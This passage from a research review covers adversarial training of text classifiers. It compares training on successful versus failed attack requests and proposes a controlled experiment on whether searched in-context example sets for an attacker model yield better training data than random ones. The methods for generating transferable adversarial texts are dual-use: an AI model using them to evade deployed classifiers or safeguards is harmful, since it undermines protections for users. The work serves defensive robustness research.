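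Hu and colleagues compared training on the 16 generated requests that worked best on their model with training on the 16 that worked worst. The best gave 78% robustness to Inpainting and the worst gave 39%, while the trained models answered harmless requests equally often. Training on one good request per behaviour gave 46%. This shows that successful attacks make better training data than failed ones. But Hu and colleagues ranked the requests by success on one model, so they didn't test whether attacks that transfer better also make better training data. Li and colleagues didn't test this either, because they trained only on TF-Attack's texts and not on less transferable ones.

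A direct test would start with texts from a single attack that all fooled the source model and whose labels had been checked. Researchers would try these texts on several other models, then train one classifier on texts that fooled most of those models and another on an equal number that fooled few, with the same mix of topics and lengths. Any difference in robustness between the two classifiers would be much easier to attribute to how well the training texts transfer.

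### Isolating the choice of in-context examples

None of these studies shows whether a better example set produces better training data. REACT comes closest, but its chosen pair and its sampled pairs came from different kinds of text. A clean experiment would change only the example sets:

1. Take one attacker model, one pool of example pairs and one collection of originals. Draw ten example sets at random and run ten separate searches, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky set.
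2. Have the attacker model write texts with each set until 2,000 have fooled the source models and passed a label check by people who don't know which set produced them. Use the same originals for every set as far as possible.
3. Train a fresh classifier on each batch, with the same ordinary data, number of training steps and settings. Train further classifiers with no added texts and with 2,000 ordinary paraphrases.
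4. Attack every finished classifier afresh with methods that played no part in the search or the training, at several query budgets. Repeat the training with a classifier design that wasn't among the source models, and measure accuracy on ordinary text throughout.

The paraphrases are a control, as they would be in a test of transfer. If classifiers trained on them do as well as the others, the deliberate attack added nothing. Equal batch sizes matter because searching usually produces more successes from the same number of attempts, and more training data could improve the classifier even if each text were no better.

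The comparison should treat each example set as one observation. If the attack success rate against the finished classifiers varies between sets with a standard deviation of two percentage points, ten random and ten searched sets would give a margin of error of about two points on the difference. Testing one classifier of each kind on thousands of reviews couldn't show that the kind of set caused the difference, because one unusual set or training run might account for all of it.

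If the two kinds of set train equally robust classifiers, searching can still reduce the total number of rewrites, but only when many successful texts are needed. At a success rate of 50%, each successful text takes two rewrites on average. At 60%, it takes 1.67, which saves a third of a rewrite per text. A greedy search that used 24,000 rewrites would therefore need 72,000 successful texts to save as many rewrites as it used. Someone who needs 2,000 texts would do better to pick examples at random and run the attacker model a little longer.
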